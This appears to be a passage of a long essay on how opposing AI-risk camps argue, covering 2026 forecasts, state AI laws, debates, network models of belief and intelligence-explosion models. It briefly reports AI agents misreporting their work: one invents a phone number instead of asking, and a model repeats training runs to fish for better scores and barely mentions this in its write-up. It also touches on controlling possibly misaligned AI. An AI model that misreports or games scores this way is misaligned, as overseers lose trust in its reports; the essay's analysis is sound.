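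The authors also agree that nobody should rely on alignment as the only defence, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Two months earlier, AI as Normal Technology had said that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The other three authors, from AI 2027, still expect such controls to fail against superhuman AI, so they see the shared advice as a way to gain time to solve alignment, while Kapoor and Narayanan see it as closer to a permanent policy.

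In a footnote to the point about critical systems, the more worried side says that people might sensibly hand important decisions to AI one day, after someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled. Kapoor and Narayanan, the less worried side, expect people to keep controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

Cautious wording also made agreement easier, because the forecasts rule out so little. The authors think it "possible" that a single AI system will saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 by 2027 or 2028. They also say that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

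### The forecasts a year later

The forecast about benchmarks is on track. In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues wrote in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that AI had saturated many prominent benchmarks within two years and was close to saturating many of their replacements. Anthropic had said much the same about its tests of its Mythos Preview model. The deadline for the stronger possibility, that one system saturates all of the listed benchmarks, is the end of 2028.

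It is too early to settle the forecast about simple tasks, but a test by Kapoor and colleagues supports it so far. They asked an AI agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it 10 days later. But the agent could not find login details that the team had already given it, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one. The statement had given a similar example of an AI that fails to book a flight and then lies about it. One run cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that an AI can complete a long, awkward job and still make mistakes that few people would make.

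Another forecast already looks doubtful. The statement says that before strong AGI, AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". In January 2026, Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor set hundreds of agents to build a web browser. They ran for a week without interruption and wrote more than a million lines of code. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for the public, so the authors could reply that they meant working *well* for long periods. But they didn't say that, and a week is a long time for software to work unsupervised.

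Strong AGI has not arrived, which is what all five expected, but the *AI 2027* authors' forecasts have moved closer to the statement's deadline. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland estimated a median of about 1.25 years for the further step to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Adding that to Kokotajlo's date gives autumn 2029, still after the deadline. That date is probably too early because either step could take far longer than its median, which is why Lifland's own median dates for the two milestones are three years apart.

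Nobody can check yet whether AI will matter as much as the internet, and the authors offered no measure for it.

### Does mathematics count as new science?

The joint statement's boldest forecast is that by early 2029 AIs "will not be able to independently discover new science." The mathematical results of 2026 put this in question much sooner than the authors expected.

In February, a challenge called First Proof gave people a week to answer ten research-level questions with their AI models. The models solved more than half, "with varying levels of autonomy", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In July, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem unsolved since 1939, and Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning. OpenAI then announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had solved or made substantial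 progress on several decades-old problems, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in September.

That month OpenAI also released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Scientific American judged that the problem as written was solved, though some experts thought the solution exploited a loophole in the wording.

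The largest result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. No readable version exists yet. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages.

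Whether these results refute the forecast depends partly on what "independently" means. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The key ideas behind the Navier–Stokes solution came from two mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. An earlier result comes closer to independent discovery. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a member of staff told Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but along the way it unexpectedly improved a longstanding result that nobody had asked it to work on, raising the proven minimum share of the relevant numbers that obey the hypothesis from about 42% to 67%.

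The forecast also depends on the meaning of "science", which the statement doesn't define. The authors probably had experimental science in mind. Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow progress because AI must learn from the real world. This matters least in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without a laboratory or a clinical trial. Toner and colleagues likewise point out that in many fields even the best experts need the result of one experiment to design the next. If "science" means experimental science, mathematics doesn't count and the forecast still stands.

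The agents did worse at AI research, which is experimental. In a July 2026 study, agents worked for six days on the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' human authors rejected what the agents produced.

Still, many readers would call a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a scientific discovery, and by that definition, whether the forecast was right depends on how much the mathematicians helped. If someone reports in 2027 that an AI chose and proved an important theorem without guidance, the authors will need the narrower meaning of "science" to defend their forecast, and they should have specified that meaning in 2025.

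Agreement between opponents is stronger evidence when they are likely to make different mistakes, but it does not prove they are right. These five authors had read much of the same research, had met repeatedly, and had all made their forecasts before the results of 2026, so they could share some mistakes. The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament disagreed about extinction, yet both underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The five authors' agreement is still useful for policy, because governments have to act before anyone knows which worldview is right.

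### Shared policies that became law

Three American states have enacted parts of what the authors recommended, though not because of the statement. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 that September, both before the statement appeared.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the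 first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The joint statement had gone further, calling for auditors to evaluate systems during training as well as at the end.

These laws do less to address the danger of a secret burst of progress. Toner and colleagues found that SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice reveal little about how far companies have automated their own research. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that disclosure rules still did not cover the vast majority of this information. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

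One argument against demanding too much disclosure by law is that companies already share information informally, and a strict mandate might lead them to let their lawyers decide what to release. Some people with government experience made this point at the CSET workshop. Fist and colleagues would make reports about incidents and risk management compulsory but leave most technical data about automation to voluntary disclosure. That compromise is weakest in the case the joint statement warns about, because a company that wanted to keep rapid progress secret could withhold the data.

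Governments have also been slow to build the expertise that the authors recommended. Fist and colleagues say the United States lacks institutions with the resources to keep up with the automation of AI research. They propose at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models.

### The missing indicators

The joint statement ends by calling for metrics that would show early which of the two futures is coming, and says its authors are "continuing to collaborate" on them. They do not appear to have published any joint metrics by early December 2026.

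CSET's report on the workshop comes closest to a shared list of what to track. Larsen helped write it, and its authors thank Kapoor for contributing to the discussion. The report recommends tracking whether AI can complete very long tasks, handle messy tasks with vague goals, and learn new facts and skills as it works. It also recommends tracking the size of the tasks AI companies delegate to their own models. But it sets no thresholds that would count for or against either side.

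Toner and colleagues also doubt that such evidence could settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away results it did not expect. Suppose AI still struggles to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress will see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress will blame the software that connects the AI to the computer and predict that it will soon catch up. The two sides in the joint statement could have this same argument if AI cannot book a flight in 2029.

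Each side has developed its own measurements. The App Store test was the first study by CRUX, a project that Kapoor and Narayanan help lead. Its 17 founding authors hold a range of views about the future of AI, but none of them co-wrote *AI 2027*. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that CRUX's researchers recorded their predictions before the project's second study, in which agents failed to produce acceptable AI papers. Recording predictions in advance makes it harder to explain away a result, and a joint project between the two sides could do this too.

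In August 2026 AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed described in its scenario, *AI 2027*. It said its biggest error was about how aware the public would be of AI. It had also expected China to consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not seem to have happened. It now also bases its forecasts on how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue the leading AI company earns. These measures can show that events are moving more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, but they can't show that Kapoor and Narayanan are right, because the two expect slow social effects even if AI's capabilities grow quickly.

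A useful indicator would be a quantity for which the two sides predict different values. A reader who commented on the statement asked whether it would still count as "normal" if, by 2027, AI did 60–70% of the tasks in AI research while people still provided the important new ideas. The resulting speedup in AI research could be one such quantity. Each side could predict it and then compare its prediction with the measured speedup.

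## What engagement gives onlookers and what it costs

None of the five researchers who wrote the joint statement changed sides, and few others who argued with the opposing camp did. Their exchanges may still have been worthwhile if they informed listeners, exposed weak arguments, identified policies that both sides support or corrected caricatures.

The evidence for these benefits is uneven. The joint statement is good evidence that opponents can find shared policies, because anyone can read it. Shlegeris's short chat with Bensinger about MacAskill's review shows that a conversation can correct a caricature. The *AI 2027* team found a weak argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's case against estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. But these are single cases, and nobody has counted how often such exchanges leave people more confused. The effect on listeners is easier to measure.

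### An audience at Harvard

Soares thinks that arguments persuade bystanders more often than opponents, and in March 2026 he helped test their effect on an audience. At a public book event at Harvard, he spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that superhuman AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, of the university's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One counterargument was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

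Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. For the main question, adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up, and 6 moved down. The table omits one person who had never heard the arguments before.

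| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of answering the same question twice or wanting to agree with the speaker. The ranges are also so wide that someone who went from 59% to 61% would add 20 points to the total, while someone who went from 41% to 59% would add nothing. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and was already far more worried than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Nobody asked whether the change lasted beyond that evening.

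The weaker effect on people who knew the subject fits the eight-week study, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Listeners who had just learned a lot may have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have an hour before, which could explain part of the pattern. The fall among experts comes from two people out of ten, which is too few to show a trend.

Listeners also became more confident in their answers, especially those who had known only a little beforehand. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people were updating their beliefs. But it could also mean that newcomers became surer about a question that still divides specialists. A persuasive sceptic might have moved the same people in the other direction. To test this, researchers could randomly assign listeners to hear an advocate, a sceptic or both, and survey them again a month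 later.

### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, hosted both sides in Toronto in June 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained support won. Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

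Those votes are hard to interpret because the speakers were arguing about several questions at once. LeCun suggested that there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. Two doctors who agreed on every medical fact could disagree in the same way about whether measles threatens a well-vaccinated town. Some of the disagreement was real, though, since LeCun also thinks the problem is easy.

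The motion didn't specify a date or a kind of AI, but all four speakers argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive or whether language models could lead to it. They also switched between arguing about whether the danger exists and what governments should do about it. Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, which could be true even if the threat is real. A listener who changed their vote to "no" might have decided that the risk is small or distant, that engineers will deal with it, or that other problems matter more.

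An interviewer such as Kestin can stop and ask what a speaker means, but debaters who are trying to win votes have little reason to point out that an opponent's claim is compatible with their own. This supports Pinker's reason for declining Alexander's challenge. A public debate does have one advantage over a private conversation, because anyone can watch the recording and work out where the speakers talked past each other.

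### Invited conversations at The Curve

The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley, California, relies mainly on private conversation. The Golden Gate Institute for AI has held it since 2024. The organisers invite AI researchers, executives, safety advocates, accelerationists, union leaders, politicians and journalists, and encourage them to skip sessions and talk to one another. Some sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so speakers can go beyond their public positions.

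Attendees have praised The Curve warmly. After the 2025 meeting, the organisers' newsletter, Second Thoughts, published a collection of testimonials, *Reflections on The Curve*. Sabrina Ross, who works on AI policy at Meta, wrote that people who fear AI and people who welcome it often start from the same facts and favour many of the same remedies. Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, was surprised to find people on the left and right who shared her concern about how much AI assistants will know about their users. Randi Weingarten, the president of a teachers' union, heard dozens of ideas her union had not considered and hoped to use them in its training.

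These reports are weak evidence that The Curve improves understanding. The organisers asked only a few of about 350 attendees, and people who enjoy an event usually praise it. Nobody tested whether participants could describe their opponents' views better afterwards.

The organisers also say that participants expect AI to be transformative, so the guest list leaves out some of the disagreement. In 2025 attendees could stick pins in a board to show how important they thought AI would become. Only one of the dozens of pins was at the level of cars, electricity and the internet, the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, and the person who had set up the board later explained that this pin was an example to show people how to use it.

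Even people who attend the same conference can avoid arguing. One attendee who worried about extinction chose to skip talks that treated AI as a normal technology. Another reported that people responded with polite confusion when told about the attendee's work on technology to help autonomous AI agents proliferate.

In *A Coalition For The Future*, policy researcher Anton Leicht describes a more concrete result of the 2025 meeting. Many private conversations there were about a deal in which safety advocates would get federal regulation of the most advanced models, and accelerationists would get a federal law overriding many state AI laws. Leicht met few people who would have refused this deal, but he also found deep distrust left over from earlier political fights. In December 2026 New York and Illinois are still preparing to enforce their own laws, so agreement at the conference has not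 yet produced the deal. The joint statement is better evidence of The Curve's value, since Carlini drew on conversations there when he drafted it.

Accounts of the October 2026 meeting describe a darker mood. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, found "fear and dread bordering on panic" beneath the friendliness. Most people he spoke to seemed to think AI would begin to take over its own development within three to six months unless something changed. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, heard several speakers say that people may want to limit how intelligent AI systems become. He thought their apparent agreement was newsworthy, although they gave few details and nobody can yet enforce such a limit.

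The Chatham House Rule prevented Newton from naming these speakers, so readers can't tell whether they came from opposing camps or whether any of them had changed their minds. Pariser warns that he saw only a small part of the event. Both writers link the new mood to the Hugging Face break-in, which probably did more to create it than any conversation at the conference.

### Time, false balance and conformity

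A two-and-a-half-day conference with 350 people takes 875 days of their time in total, about four years of one person's work. This may be worthwhile if a few conversations lead to something like the joint statement. It is harder to justify for researchers who have already argued with one another for dozens of hours.

A debate with two speakers on each side can also suggest that informed opinion is evenly divided. A typical AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, which could justify either a yes or a no, so they would have had no obvious side in the Munk Debate. The Harvard event avoided an artificial contest, but nobody on stage was there to defend the sceptical view as their own. Organisers of either kind of event could begin by showing the audience how expert opinion is distributed.

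People who talk to one another may also converge too easily, even if nobody is biased or afraid to dissent. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) explains this in *Beliefs and Social Networks* with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles, then announces which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose the first three people all say "red", but the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red.

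The first speaker must have drawn at least two red marbles, which is enough to cancel out the fourth person's draw. The second speaker's answer adds a little more evidence for red. The third would probably have said "red" whatever they drew, so their answer adds almost nothing. The fourth person sensibly says "red" too, and so does everyone after them. Someone who hears ten people agree may therefore be hearing the evidence of only two. Laboratory groups have shown much the same effect, although some people stick to their own draws, which helps those who come later.

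Something similar could happen at a meeting where one respected speaker after another says danger is near. Participants could reduce the problem by writing down their estimates before they talk, as forecasters did in the eight-week study.

### Why researchers should not all choose the best method

Agreement has another drawback if it leads everyone to do the same research. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do better when some of its members work on theories they consider less promising.

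Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods. One has a 60% chance of working and the other a 30% chance, and putting more than one person on a method doesn't improve its chances. If all ten choose the more promising method, they have a 60% chance of success. If one of them tries the other method instead, the chance that at least one method works rises to 72%, assuming the methods succeed or fail independently.

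Kitcher suggested that the desire for credit could produce this division of labour. In the example, suppose each successful method earns a prize, shared equally by the people who worked on it. With all ten on the more promising method, each can expect 6% of a prize on average. The first to switch to the other method can expect 30%. Even people who want only credit therefore gain by switching until three of them work on the less promising method.

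In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman objected that this solution has scientists pursuing theories they believe are wrong. He showed that a community can also keep working on several approaches if its members see fewer of one another's results.

### How shared results can mislead a group

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment and a new one. They know exactly how well the old treatment works, and using it teaches them nothing about the new one. Each researcher uses whichever treatment they think is better. At first only two of them, C and D, think the new treatment is probably better, so only they test it.

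The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests happen to give discouraging results. A discouraging result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. A researcher who learns of one discouraging result should therefore multiply their odds in favour of the new treatment by 40/60, or two-thirds. A researcher who learns of both should multiply them by four-ninths. The table shows each researcher's probability that the new treatment is better.

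| Researcher | Before the tests | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own result, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If the researchers share their results, all four end up below 50% and return to the old treatment. They get no more evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If they don't share, D stays above 50% and tests the new treatment again. An encouraging result, which has a 60% chance, would bring D back to 66%. When the researchers share, they all reason correctly, but the two tests have a 16% chance of misleading them in this way.

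Zollman then simulated larger groups thousands of times. In some groups everyone saw everyone else's results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. The rings found the better option more often but took much longer.

### When less communication helps

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions. Zollman had compared an option that succeeds 50% of the time with one that succeeds 50.1% of the time. They tested larger differences, with groups of ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round. When the better option succeeded 51% of the time, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% it disappeared.

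The advantage also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option in 99.12% of simulations and the ring in all of them. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Limiting communication therefore helps mainly when a small group gathers little data at a time and the options are hard to tell apart.

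Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than ignoring good data. Some researchers can keep testing an unpopular option after seeing everyone's results, or the community can demand more evidence before abandoning an option. In the paper's 2016 preprint, they called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation", but in the published version they conclude only that people should be somewhat less confident that the effect occurs in real communities.

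### Does AI risk research meet the conditions?

The answer depends on what researchers are studying. Researchers who forecast AI progress have plenty of data, so they have little to gain from ignoring one another's results. Those who study whether anyone can align a superintelligence have very little data, and if only a few people are working on an approach, one or two discouraging experiments could lead all of them to drop it, as in Zollman's example.

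Still, AI risk research differs from the model in important ways. The simulated researchers can recognise a success and know which success rates are possible, whereas alignment researchers disagree about what would count as success. They also exchange data, while people in debates mostly exchange arguments and opinions. The ring is more reliable but slower, and anyone who shares Christiano's worry about the coming year would find it hard to recommend a method that might take a hundred times longer.

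It is better for this field that researchers persist in their own approaches than that they isolate themselves from one another. Soares and Christiano's stubbornness made it harder for them to agree, but it also helped keep different approaches alive among people who knew each other's evidence. AI safety and AI ethics researchers could likewise read one another's results without adopting the same research agenda. There have to be limits to this persistence, though, because a researcher whom no result could discourage would never abandon a bad approach.

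AI companies may already have converged too much. At The Curve in 2026, a friend of Pariser's who works at a major AI company had just heard a rival's alignment plan. The friend told him, with some disappointment, that it was "basically the same as ours" and that nobody had a reasonable plan beyond the next 14 months. The companies may have chosen the same plan because it is the best available, or because their researchers read the same papers and go to the same conferences. Either way, a serious flaw in one company's plan would probably be in the other's too.

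## The unfinished debate on AI that improves AI

AI companies will have less time to find better alignment plans if AI improves very quickly once it does most of the research itself. *AI 2027* forecasts extremely fast progress at that point, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automating the research would lead to superintelligence. Both sides accept that AI already helps AI researchers, but they disagree about whether it could speed up research enough to fit several years of progress into one, and whether the acceleration would then continue.

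Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating if computing power and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Both have to be fixed for the question to be precise, because increasing either could also speed up progress.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI for several weeks in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could go from below human level to far above it within weeks or even hours, which he called "foom". *List of disagreements in AI safety* quotes his phrase for how this might start: "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team would combine published insights with some deep insights of its own to build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

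Hanson thought intelligence consists of thousands of specific abilities, so a small project could not overtake the rest of the world in all of them at once. He expected AI developers to trade with and copy one another, and therefore to advance together.

Hanson thought economic growth could speed up sharply, although people sometimes remember him as expecting slow change. He had noticed that the world economy began to double much faster after the invention of farming, and faster again after the Industrial Revolution. He thought another such jump could bring a doubling every month or less. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed less about whether growth could become explosive than about whether it would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky, who expected it to happen inside one project, found this so alarming because a project that outgrew everyone else could impose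 its AI's goals on the world.

### Slow and fast takeoff

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* made the dispute easier to test by defining takeoff in terms of how quickly world output doubles. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling.

World output now grows by about 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Suppose output stands at 100 in 2030. In a slow takeoff it might reach 200 in 2034 and 400 in 2035. In a fast one it might reach only 113 in 2034, then 226 in 2035. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had. He also pointed out that "slow" does not mean "later", because in a slow takeoff weaker AI systems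 would already have transformed the economy before the most powerful ones arrived.

Yudkowsky did not expect such a warning from the economy. He thought regulation and slow adoption could keep AI's economic effects small until some system became good enough to improve AI by itself.

Christiano's definition fits the arguments of 2025 and 2026 less well. Suppose AI models improve gradually, but companies and governments are slow to adopt them. If output then doubles within a year, this counts as a fast takeoff under the definition, even though the technology never improved suddenly. Researchers who expect rapid progress inside AI companies now mostly ask how fast AI research itself will go.

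### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

In a simple model, AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on those chips and work on the next improvement. But they find the easiest ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

The result depends on the return to research, *r*, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

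| Return (*r*) | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 192 months | 1,023 years |
| 0.83 | 13.8 months | 15.9 months | 21.2 months | 20.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | 11.0 months | 10.0 months | 8.2 years |
| 1.89 | 8.7 months | 6.2 months | 3.3 months | 3.5 years |

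Progress accelerates when the return is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. Three of the returns in the table are published estimates that Tadepalli lists or calculates: 0.83 from computer chess, 1.89 from language models, and his own central estimate of 1.07. His 95% range runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data do not show whether the return for AI research is above or below 1.

Whether the return exceeds the threshold is also a poor guide to timing. With a return of 1.07, progress would take about 11 years to become twice as fast, and few people would call that an explosion. But if full automation cut the first doubling from a year to a month, every time in the table would be a twelfth as long, and ten doublings would take less than two years even with a return of 0.83. Progress can therefore be dramatic for a while even if it eventually slows, and two people who disagree about whether the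 return exceeds the threshold may expect similar progress over the next two years.

### Human work, computing power and slow tests

In the simple model, AI does all the work. If people still had to do a tenth of it and nothing could replace that tenth, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI finished the rest instantly. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.

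He estimates this from AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's set of software and research tasks, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The calculation assumes that task length determines what AI can do, which is doubtful for short tasks that require good judgement.

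Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Software efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, and knowing exactly how fast it improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

His model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. They test most ideas by training AI models, so a larger workforce may only wait longer for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used two models to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. They found that it does so easily in one model but hardly at all in the other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models.

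A formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt falls between these answers. In it, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so ten times as much labour with the same computing power would produce about 3.5 times as much progress. If labour could not replace computing power at all, and researchers were already using every chip, the extra labour would produce no extra progress.

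Time can also be a limit. Suppose the return is 1.89 but every doubling requires a test that takes about three months and can't be shortened. Progress would accelerate until the fifth doubling, then continue at a steady rate of about four doublings a year. That limit would prevent an endless explosion but would still allow a fourfold speedup. Limits are usually tighter outside AI research, as with the clinical trials in Narayanan's example, so AI could improve very quickly while medicine changed slowly.

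### Can AI do the research?

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time. Neither model had seen the human method or had access to the internet.

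Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's score would have been 35% on a more generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably and seemed to copy earlier techniques. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned it in its final write-up. The newer GPT-6 Astra did better, apparently because it had learned about the human method in training, but still did not match that method's gain.

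This result favours people who expect slow progress, because the models lacked good ideas, struggled to carry out a known one, and wrote reports that people would have to check line by line. Those who expect fast progress can reply that it covers only one problem, that newer models were out before the results appeared, and that a model from a year earlier would have done far worse. Both sides should raise their estimates of how fast progress will be if a model matched several human methods it had never seen, at a similar cost and with an honest report, and lower them if much stronger models kept failing.

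The CRUX project's study of two unpublished papers tested a more open-ended kind of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for experiments. On a six-point scale, the papers' human authors gave the agents' work a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after a small or badly designed experiment, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

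The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan also had a public position to defend. But a second run with a different model failed in much the same way. Beforehand, 12 collaborators gave the agents a median 30% chance of producing an acceptable paper. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical problems expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents did all the engineering. The study partly supports each side, because AI was worse at judgement than the fast forecasts need but better at engineering than most of these collaborators had expected.

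The same model did much better when it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce measurable faults, such as deception and flattery. Its best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from the researchers' ideas did not improve its results.

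An important crux is therefore how much AI research consists of improving a score, and Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows. If most of it does, AI could greatly speed up progress without ever writing an acceptable paper. But if progress depends on occasional ideas of a new kind, better engineering would help people test those ideas sooner but would not supply them.

### Has progress already accelerated?

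The most important recent evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks studying how fast the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

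These findings are compatible with the failures in the two tests, because AI can speed up researchers long before it can replace them. But outsiders cannot check the findings properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data.

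Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, that speedup takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the current increase in labour at about tenfold because ideas keep getting harder to find. She writes that if this speedup feeds back on itself, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

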